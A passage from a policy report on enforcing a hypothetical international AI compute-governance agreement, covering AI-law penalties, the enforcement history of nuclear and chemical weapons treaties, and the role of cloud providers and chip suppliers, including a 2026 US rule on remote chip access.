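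Investigators have less evidence of hidden sites but sometimes more time to find them. If they had a 20 percent chance each month of finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, they would have an 87 percent chance of finding it in the nine months it needs to reach the threshold. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about a month, leaving investigators roughly one chance to find it.

An Enforcer that stops runs in progress can manage without ruinous fines, but it still needs enough coercive power to halt a particular data center within days, even if the owner and perhaps the owner's government object. The US government could probably do that to a company at home, as its treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 suggests. No outsider can do it to a superpower without that superpower's consent, unless the parties build the means into the chips or use force.

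### What existing laws could charge

Current laws on AI developers rely mostly on fines, and the American state laws set them low. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Legislators had reduced that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Large developers violate the law if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident, or fail to follow their own safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

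New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state has not yet fined anyone under it. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the maximum fine will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would not cover the invented run.

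EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit in November to enforce the law. A dedicated staff could raise q, which may improve compliance more than a higher maximum penalty would. Secrecy weakens deterrence. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's public records law will not apply to those reports. Customers and investors may therefore never learn of an incident, and the developer would then avoid reputational damage that could have cost it more than the fine.

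The European Union's AI Act comes closest to the invented agreement. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10^25 operations. The Commission can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to withdraw a model from the European market, which takes away part of the gain, though the company could still use the model elsewhere.

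US export controls punish a different offense, the unlicensed transfer of goods or technology. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Individuals who willfully break the rules can also go to prison. Actual penalties can be far below the maximum. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales worth about $1.1 billion to the Chinese company Huawei, for which the maximum would have been about $2.2 billion.

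The table compares the maximum penalties with a training run that costs $300 million, an illustrative figure within the range for the largest models.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine | Share of a $300 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | 0.3% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.3%, then 1% |
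| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | 200% for a company with revenue of $20 billion |
| US export controls, civil penalty | In force | $300,000 before inflation, or twice the transaction | 400% for an illegal sale of 20,000 chips at $30,000 each |

Whether a fine is too small depends on what the violator gains by breaking the rule, which can be much less than the value of the model. If declaring a run means only filling in a form, a developer saves little by staying silent, and a likely fine of $1 million may well be enough to deter it. California and New York mainly require documents and reports, so their fines are less absurd than they look as percentages. But if a declaration could lead an agency to forbid the run, staying silent is worth as much as the model. A developer willing to spend $58 million on the hypothetical run would hardly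 give it up to avoid a $1 million fine, even if detection and punishment were certain.

StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes some legislators' proposal for a second version of the law, which would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power available to AI companies. Unlike a fine, a limit on computing power could prevent a developer from building a model.

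## What happened after verified violations of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

A government can fine a company or shut down its data center, but no one has that kind of authority over a state that breaks a treaty. Other governments have to decide whether to respond, often in a council where the violator has allies. There is a long record of such decisions under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and in several cases inspectors had established the main facts before governments began arguing over penalties.

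### What the two agencies can do

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights.

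The IAEA Board can find a violation by a majority of the members voting, and no member has a veto. Its penalties are mild, though, because a state with a secret weapons program seldom depends on the IAEA's help.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention follows a similar sequence. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members and decides by a two-thirds majority, asks the violator to correct the situation by a deadline. If the violator doesn't, the Conference of all 193 members can suspend its rights under the treaty. If a violation seriously damages the treaty's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures such as trade restrictions. As Ifft notes, the Conference must also bring cases "of particular gravity" to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

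Neither agency commands any force or can order its members to impose sanctions. The Security Council can authorize force and order sanctions, but only if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members votes against. A single permanent member can therefore block the strongest responses even when a majority at the agency has found a violation.

### Iraq before and after 1991

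IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s. In 1990 the agency's head of safeguards called Iraq's cooperation "exemplary". After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access, and within months they found a large secret program to enrich uranium, a process that can produce material for a bomb. The earlier inspectors had checked what Iraq declared, and Iraq had done the forbidden work elsewhere.

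The Board found Iraq in non-compliance on July 18, 1991. The Security Council had already imposed a near-total trade embargo over the invasion of Kuwait, and it kept the embargo in place to make Iraq disarm. Inspectors spent the next seven years finding and destroying equipment.

Conditions for enforcement have rarely been as favorable as they were in Iraq, which had lost a war and had no protector willing to block the first demands. Support still faded. NIPP found that only two permanent members of the Security Council, the United States and the United Kingdom, kept insisting on full compliance, while several Council members wanted to resume normal, profitable relations with Iraq. In December 1998 the two countries bombed Iraq for four days because it was obstructing inspections. NIPP considers the bombing counterproductive, and inspectors did not return for nearly four years.

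In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons it no longer had. Ifft recalls that Washington had promised UN inspectors incriminating information before the war but did not provide it, either because it held some back or because the information did not exist. NIPP credits the war with resolving the violations and uncovering the full truth, though it says the toll was enormous. But most of Iraq's disarmament took place under inspection in the 1990s.

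### Governments that wanted the matter closed

In 1992 Romania's government disclosed that its communist predecessor had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The new government invited inspectors to investigate. The IAEA's Board found non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council for information only. Nobody imposed a penalty, and the government that would have deserved one had fallen in 1989.

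Libya's violation was much larger. It had bought uranium enrichment equipment and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence agencies discovered this, but the IAEA did not. In October 2003, the authorities diverted to Italy a ship carrying parts for the program. Libya had been negotiating secretly with the American and British governments for months, and it renounced its program that December. In March 2004, the Board found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation and again reported to the Council for information only. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions on Libya the same year.

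South Korea was treated even more leniently. In 2004 it disclosed that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, which it said the government had not known about. They had also separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. The amounts were of the same order of magnitude as Romania's, but the Board expressed "serious concern" without formally finding non-compliance. South Korea's cooperation and its alliance with the United States probably helped.

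These cases ended easily because each government wanted to resolve them. The IAEA mainly had to confirm that the forbidden work had stopped. But Libya's example lost its appeal after NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. North Korea's foreign ministry then said that the earlier disarmament deal had been a way of leaving Libya defenseless. A state deciding whether to give up a forbidden program has to believe that Enforcers will keep their promises afterwards.

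### Thirteen years before sanctions on North Korea

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all on one occasion. IAEA scientists analyzed samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, then announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT.

On April 1, 1993, the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya opposed. China, which had a veto in the Security Council, allowed a resolution that only urged North Korea to comply. In June 1994 the Board suspended most of the IAEA's technical assistance to North Korea, the strongest penalty it could impose by itself. North Korea withdrew from the agency three days later, which further reduced the IAEA's influence over it.

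The United States was meanwhile seeking UN sanctions and considering military action. In October 1994 it reached a deal, the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea froze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in the decision. The Security Council had not yet adopted any sanctions over the nuclear program, so the prospect of new ones may have mattered more than the existing American ones.

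The freeze broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium program. North Korea expelled the inspectors and again announced it was leaving the treaty. In February 2003 the Board referred the case to the Council a second time, with no votes against. Ifft, writing about two years later, noted that the Council had still taken no action. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and more than thirteen years after the Board's original finding.

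The Council tightened the sanctions after later tests, with the votes of Russia and China. But in 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel of experts that investigated breaches of the sanctions. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) notes that the panel had documented Russia's own illegal dealings with North Korea. The sanctions remain in force, and eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team. But that team represents a group of like-minded governments, so it cannot claim to report for the UN.

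### The reactor in the Syrian desert

On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that it believed to be an unfinished nuclear reactor. Israel had found the violation, judged it and imposed the penalty before the IAEA knew about the site. The United States shared its intelligence with the agency seven months later. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building, but the inspectors still found particles of processed uranium.

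The agency concluded in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. On June 9 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

By then the Board could no longer stop the project, and its finding mainly established that Syria had broken the rules. Syria kept denying that the building was a reactor and for years refused access to related sites. Inspectors took samples at three of them in 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, and the government that replaced his agreed to further access in 2025.

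### Iran and the reversed veto

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with Russia and China voting for the referral. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that the Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it refused. Much heavier American and European restrictions on oil and banking followed and helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. The procedure had worked against an unwilling state, but the deal came nearly thirteen years after Natanz was revealed.

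The negotiators of the 2015 deal expected that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they included a provision, known as the snapback, that made the return of sanctions the default. If any party to the deal complained to the Council of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so one Western power could restore sanctions even if every other member objected.

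The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran began openly exceeding them the next year. In 2020 the United States tried to use the snapback, but most of the Council said it could not because it had left the deal. France, Britain and Germany, which had stayed in, filed their own complaint on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the UN sanctions suspended received only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

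Russia and China reject this outcome. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports their position that the deal had removed all UN measures against Iran. In September 2026 they vetoed an American proposal to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions. Eleven members voted for the proposal and two abstained, according to *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The snapback had prevented a veto of the sanctions, but Russia and China could still use one to weaken their enforcement.

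A 2022 rule requires the General Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days, though the Assembly cannot override one. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) quotes China's deputy representative, who blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations". China therefore had to explain itself in public, but the panel still ended.

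### A finding, then air strikes

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in twenty years, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22.

The strikes do not appear to have been enforcement of the finding, since the two concerned different matters. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* reports that the finding was about Iran's failure, over years of investigation, to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a weapons program that ended in 2003. The bombs fell mainly on enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations months earlier, so the Board's vote may have affected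 the timing or justification of the strikes but probably not the plan itself.

Neither country had Security Council authorization for the strikes, and Israel has never joined the NPT. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes illegal, while Israel defended them as necessary to stop an imminent threat. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating at the time, which sanctions had not done.

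The strikes also ended most of what the IAEA could verify. Beforehand, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further to about 90 percent. The Jerusalem Post reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but the total that survived is unclear. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency is increasingly concerned about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and has never let inspectors enter.

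A new war began on February 28, 2026, and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the Board demanded access and a full account of the uranium. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear* (2026) reports a vote of 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions. On September 9 the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger opposed both resolutions. Article XII.C requires the Board to report non-compliance, but reporting Iran to the Council still took a second political decision, 454 days after the Board found it non-compliant.

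The Council met on October 27. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that at the Board's November meeting, the agency said its only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador had said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that no technical obstacle remained.

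Iran's president has offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, so Iran is now bargaining with something the treaty already requires. Threats can lead states to do the same under any monitoring system that relies on their consent, because the more a state fears attack, the more it gains from keeping inspectors uncertain about what it has left.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

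Rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on August 21, 2013. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no authority to name the attacker. The United States threatened to strike the Syrian government, but in September it and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international mission had shipped the last of the declared stockpile out of the country by June 2014.

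That was an impressive result for nine months' work during a civil war. Two powers with influence over Syria had wanted the same outcome. One made the threat, and the other offered Syria, its ally, a way to avoid it. NIPP did not study this case, but it concludes from three of the four cases it did study that a threat of military action may be the most effective way to induce an unwilling government to comply.

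Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons, and chemical attacks continued, many of them with chlorine. In August 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed the government for chlorine attacks on several towns and, in October 2017, for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. Russia disputed their methods and vetoed the investigation's renewal three times, once two days before the Khan Shaykhun report and twice in November, after which the investigation ended. Earlier that year, Russia and China had also vetoed sanctions over the chemical attacks.

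OPCW members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organization itself identify attackers in Syria. Its new team reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, sit on the Executive Council or hold office in the organization.

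The penalty came four years after those attacks and did little harm to Assad's government. In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members stop supplying Syria with chemicals and equipment it could use for weapons. That week Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. Members could deny Russia a seat by secret ballot, though they could not override its veto in the UN Security Council.

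Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW to inspect what remained of the program. OPCW teams began visiting sites in March 2025. The organization believes that more than 100 sites may have been part of the program, far more than Assad's government had declared. The 2014 removal, which governments had celebrated as disarmament, had therefore covered only what Syria chose to reveal. As with Romania's plutonium, a change of government led to more disclosure than a formal finding had.

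### Failures of evidence and failures of will

The table shows who held each power in these cases. The last column is a judgment about what most delayed or weakened the response.

| Case | Who found it | Who judged | Who could block | Who imposed costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors with postwar access | IAEA Board, Security Council | Permanent members | Council, then the United States and its allies | Evidence before 1991, will afterwards |
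| Romania, 1992 | Its own new government | IAEA Board | Nobody needed to | Nobody | Evidence |
| North Korea, 1993 and 2003 | IAEA scientists, US intelligence | IAEA Board | China, later Russia | Council from 2006, individual states | Will |
| Libya, 2003 | US and British intelligence | The same governments, then the IAEA Board | Libya, by refusing a deal | Mostly the United States, before the deal | Evidence |
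| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israeli intelligence | Israel, later the IAEA Board | Russia and China in the Council | Israel | Evidence, then will |
| Iran, 2002 to 2015 | Opposition group, then inspectors | IAEA Board | Permanent members, who did not | Council, United States, European Union | Slow agreement on costs |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Inspectors | IAEA Board | Russia and China | European states through the snapback; Israel and the United States by force | Will in the Council; evidence after the strikes |
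| Syria's chemical attacks | UN and OPCW investigators | The investigators, then OPCW members | Russia | OPCW members, individual states | Will |

Better verification would have helped most where inspectors lacked evidence. The IAEA missed Iraq's secret work and Libya's purchases because it knew little about what those governments had not declared. Cryptographic proofs also reveal little about undeclared activity, so sensors and a register of AI chips would do more to detect secret AI programs.

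In the cases that failed for lack of will, states protecting the violator often changed their arguments as the facts became harder to deny. Russia attacked the investigators' methods in Syria. By September 2026 nobody seriously disputed that Iran was keeping inspectors out, and Russia and China objected on other grounds. In a joint statement with Iran, quoted by the Arms Control Association, they said that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter. Between June 2025 and September 2026, votes on the Board for action against Iran rose from 19 to 23, but the Council became no more likely to act.

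Stronger evidence still affected some decisions. Governments that had disagreed about Iraq in 2003 agreed on sanctions against Iran in 2006, partly because the IAEA had documented Iran's secret nuclear work. Clear attribution also persuaded enough OPCW members to vote to suspend Syria. But in both cases, the governments persuaded by the evidence had no strong reason to protect the violator.

NIPP thinks differences in what the two sides have at stake may matter most. In three of its four cases, the violator generally cared far more about keeping the forbidden program than the Enforcers did about ending it. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il believed their survival was at risk, while the governments opposing them had trade, alliances and other crises to consider. Accurate monitoring may remind Enforcers of a violation, but it doesn't make them care as much as the violator does.

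### Whether the regimes work

The best argument for these treaties is that most members never try to break them. A history of violations leaves out the many governments that could have cheated but did not. In 1963 US President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed, under inspection, all the stockpiles they had declared, which totaled more than 72,000 tonnes.

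Verification's contribution to compliance is harder to judge. NIPP quotes the strategist Colin Gray's "arms control paradox", which holds that effective regimes are achievable only between states that do not need them. On this view, most members comply because they never wanted the weapons. That probably goes too far, because a government that does not want a bomb may change its mind if it suspects that its neighbor is building one, and regular inspections reduce that suspicion. We cannot measure this effect because we cannot observe what would have happened without the IAEA. NIPP acknowledges that its four cases cannot settle the question either, because all of them are violations.

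Some states that missed their obligations later met them without being punished. The United States and Russia both failed to destroy their chemical weapons by the final deadline of April 2012. The other members asked for regular reports and a completion date, but did not suspend either country's rights. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Patience was reasonable because both had admitted the delay and kept inspectors on site, though it is hard to imagine Iran being shown the same patience.

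The treaties fail most clearly against states with a powerful protector. Russia shielded Assad for as long as he held power. It was a reluctant Enforcer against North Korea until its growing dependence on North Korean support for the war in Ukraine made it an accomplice. The powers with vetoes have even less to fear. The NPT allows them nuclear weapons, and the Board has never found one of them in non-compliance. Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010) concedes that smaller powers would feel inhibited from acting against a major power that broke a future ban on all nuclear weapons. It endorses former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo's argument that abolition would reach a dead end unless the veto is reformed.

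The same essay observes that governments with nuclear weapons will commission studies of verification but resist assigning officials to the political questions. It tentatively suggests that this is because modern states are more comfortable with technical problems. Research on AI verification is arguably similar, as it has produced detailed designs for network taps but far less about who would respond to their readings.

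### What would be different for AI

Members of an AI agreement would have much less time to respond to a violation. The 454 days between the Board's finding on Iran and its report to the Security Council would be enough for seven consecutive training runs like the one in the invented case. Even with the thirty-day snapback, if a member complained on day 22 of the run, sanctions would begin on day 52, with the model about 87 percent trained. An AI agreement would need an interim measure that takes effect within days, such as a temporary pause, while the members debate the rest of the response.

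The snapback's main idea carries over to an AI agreement. If members agreed in advance that certain benefits would end unless a majority voted to continue them, the accused power could no longer protect itself by blocking a decision. But this gives a great deal of leverage to whoever can file a complaint. The hypothetical agreement could require complaints from two members, or a second failed check using a different method, before the countdown to ending benefits began. It could also state what happens if the complaining member has stopped complying, since that question caused much of the dispute over Iran.

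Three UN investigative bodies, on Syria, North Korea and Iran, ended in 2017, 2024 and 2026 respectively because Russia, alone or with China, blocked the Security Council from renewing their mandates. The OPCW's own team survived because the organisation's members had created it by a vote in which no state had a veto. An AI agency with a permanent mandate and its own budget would be harder to close down, though the host state could still unplug its monitoring devices.

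An interruption in monitoring could be more damaging for AI than for nuclear material. The missing Iranian uranium is a physical stock of limited size, and enriching it further takes equipment that intelligence agencies can look for. A finished model is far easier to copy and hide. If monitoring stopped for two months, the agency might find every chip in place afterwards and still not know how many copies of a new model existed or where they were.

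The outlook for AI is more hopeful in one respect, because a private developer might break the rules without its government's knowledge, whereas the states in these cases mostly ran the forbidden programs themselves. That government could then do what South Korea's did in 2004: report the violation, open the laboratory to inspectors and deal with those responsible under domestic law. Other members should encourage this, for example by treating a promptly reported violation as the company's offense rather than the government's.

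The prospects are much worse if the government sides with the developer. In the invented case, the developer's home state is one of the two rival powers and may see the new model as a national asset. That state would resemble Russia more than Syria, because it would need no protector. The records of the IAEA and the OPCW contain no case of an international body forcing such a state to stop. The closest precedent is the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union gave up after six years of pressure from its only rival and a change of leadership at home.

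## Cloud providers and chip suppliers as enforcers

A developer that no treaty body can reach still depends on other companies. The developer in the hypothetical case rents its chips from a cloud company, which bought them from a foreign supplier. That supplier relied on factories in several more countries. An intermediary is a private firm, such as a cloud provider or chip supplier, whose goods or services a violator needs. It can penalize the violator by refusing to do business with it, without a Security Council vote.

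### What a cloud provider can notice

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the first full account of this idea, describes four roles for companies that rent out compute: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against them. To enforce a reporting rule, a provider would identify the customer, including whoever owns the company that signed the contract. It would then watch for workloads large enough to fall under the rule, report them to a regulator, and refuse or end service if the customer broke the rules.

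Providers can easily estimate the size of a training run because they already bill by the hour. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer that has spent less than about $5.6 million cannot have crossed the threshold on such chips, and the provider can ignore that customer. (Less precise arithmetic can double the chip's speed and halve that dollar figure.) A provider would notice the $58 million bill for the invented run.

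A large bill could come from training a model or from running a popular chatbot, since both take a lot of compute. Training usually keeps thousands of chips synchronized and sends heavy traffic between them, which a provider can often see without reading the data. Heim and colleagues think providers could learn a fair amount from information they already collect, but checking finer details, such as which data a customer used, would need new methods.

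Customers can make themselves harder to notice by spreading work over several providers or renting through resellers. A developer that owns its data centers, as Google and Meta do, has no outside cloud provider to report it, so only its suppliers could refuse to serve it.

The United States already relies on customer checks in some chip licenses. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An outside laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States. American officials can easily supervise the laboratory's work, but they are much less likely to find out whether the customer checks are done properly, because those happen in China.

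### When third parties enforce well

Lawyers have a theory of when to rely on such firms. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) studied liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as accountants who refuse to approve false accounts. He concluded that this strategy needs four things: serious misconduct that practical penalties do not deter, gatekeepers who have too little reason of their own to intervene, gatekeepers who can reliably stop wrongdoers whatever alternatives they have, and legal rules that induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

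Undeclared training runs meet the first condition if the model is worth far more than any likely fine. They also meet the second. If the cloud company in the invented case keeps 30 percent of its revenue as profit, it loses about $17 million by turning the developer away. If regulators would discover its silence one time in five, the fine would have to exceed $86 million to make reporting the better choice. US export law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. The same maximum here would be $115 million, which would be enough if regulators imposed it.

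The fourth condition is partly met, because providers can easily detect the size of a workload but not the true owner of a shell company. The third condition is the most doubtful for cloud computing. If ten providers have enough chips for the run and each independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing it, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The developer would therefore find a willing provider about two times in three. Refusal is much more effective when the developer has only one possible seller.

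Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", gatekeepers who decide whom to let in, from "chaperones", who stay with the client and can intervene later. Chip suppliers are mostly bouncers, because they have little control over a chip after it ships unless its design allows remote restrictions. Cloud providers are chaperones, because they keep the chips and can cut off a customer's access in the middle of a job.

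### What each firm could withhold

At several points in the chip supply chain, one to three firms dominate. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon designing much of the rest. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, at 62 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Cloud computing is less concentrated. Synergy Research Group reported that the three largest providers together had 62 percent of the market in the third quarter of 2025. That figure covers all cloud infrastructure, so the shares for large AI clusters may be different.

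The last column of the table contains rough judgments, which assume that the customer has no large stockpile.

| Layer | Leading firms | What they could withhold, and from whom | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Rented compute and storage, from developers | Hours, unless the customer can move |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 60% of capacity | New chips and technical support, from data centers | Months, when the customer wants to expand |
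| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | Finished chips, from chip designers | Months, because each batch takes that long to make |
| Memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | High-bandwidth memory, from chip designers | Months |
| Lithography | ASML, all of the most advanced machines | Machines, parts and servicing, from chip factories | Months for parts, years for new factories |

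The firms with the fewest competitors are the slowest to have an effect. If ASML stopped serving a country's chip factories, that country might fall years behind, but a training run already under way would finish on schedule. In the invented case, if the supplier cancelled all further orders on day 22, the chips would still run until day 60. Only the cloud company could stop them, but it is in the developer's home state, and the government there might order it not to.

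### The US rule on rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could often rent one in another country. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which held that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. BIS repeated that position in 2014.

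A new rule narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license from anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, with "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that will supply a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The data center can be in any foreign country. Officials review applications case by case. The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

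Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The data center in the invented case has 26 times as many. At the speed assumed in that case, 760 chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 operations, so the rule covers customers well below the size of a frontier developer.

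The count applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work as one. A customer could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers without triggering the requirement. Training one large model across them would be slow and awkward, but the customer could still use them for many smaller jobs.

The rule also applies to chips that have already been delivered. If a data center begins serving these customers after it has bought its chips, its owner or operator may need a license, even if it took no part in the original export. Data centers that were already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot physically shut down servers in Malaysia, but it can threaten to withhold future shipments. This gives data centers that plan to keep buying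 American chips a strong reason to comply, though the threat is much weaker for an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

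Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule, data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all do "robust due diligence", which includes checking whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A Malaysian operator must therefore find out who owns the Singaporean company that signed the contract. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defense, because US export rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness from the avoidance. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the compute for these customers separate from the rest.

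Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that the rule still lets Chinese companies build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule also sorts customers by where they are headquartered, which is weak evidence of whether a given training run is dangerous. Case-by-case review could allow more precise controls, such as a license for a customer that proves its jobs stay under a compute limit, but the customer would first need a proof system that works at that scale.

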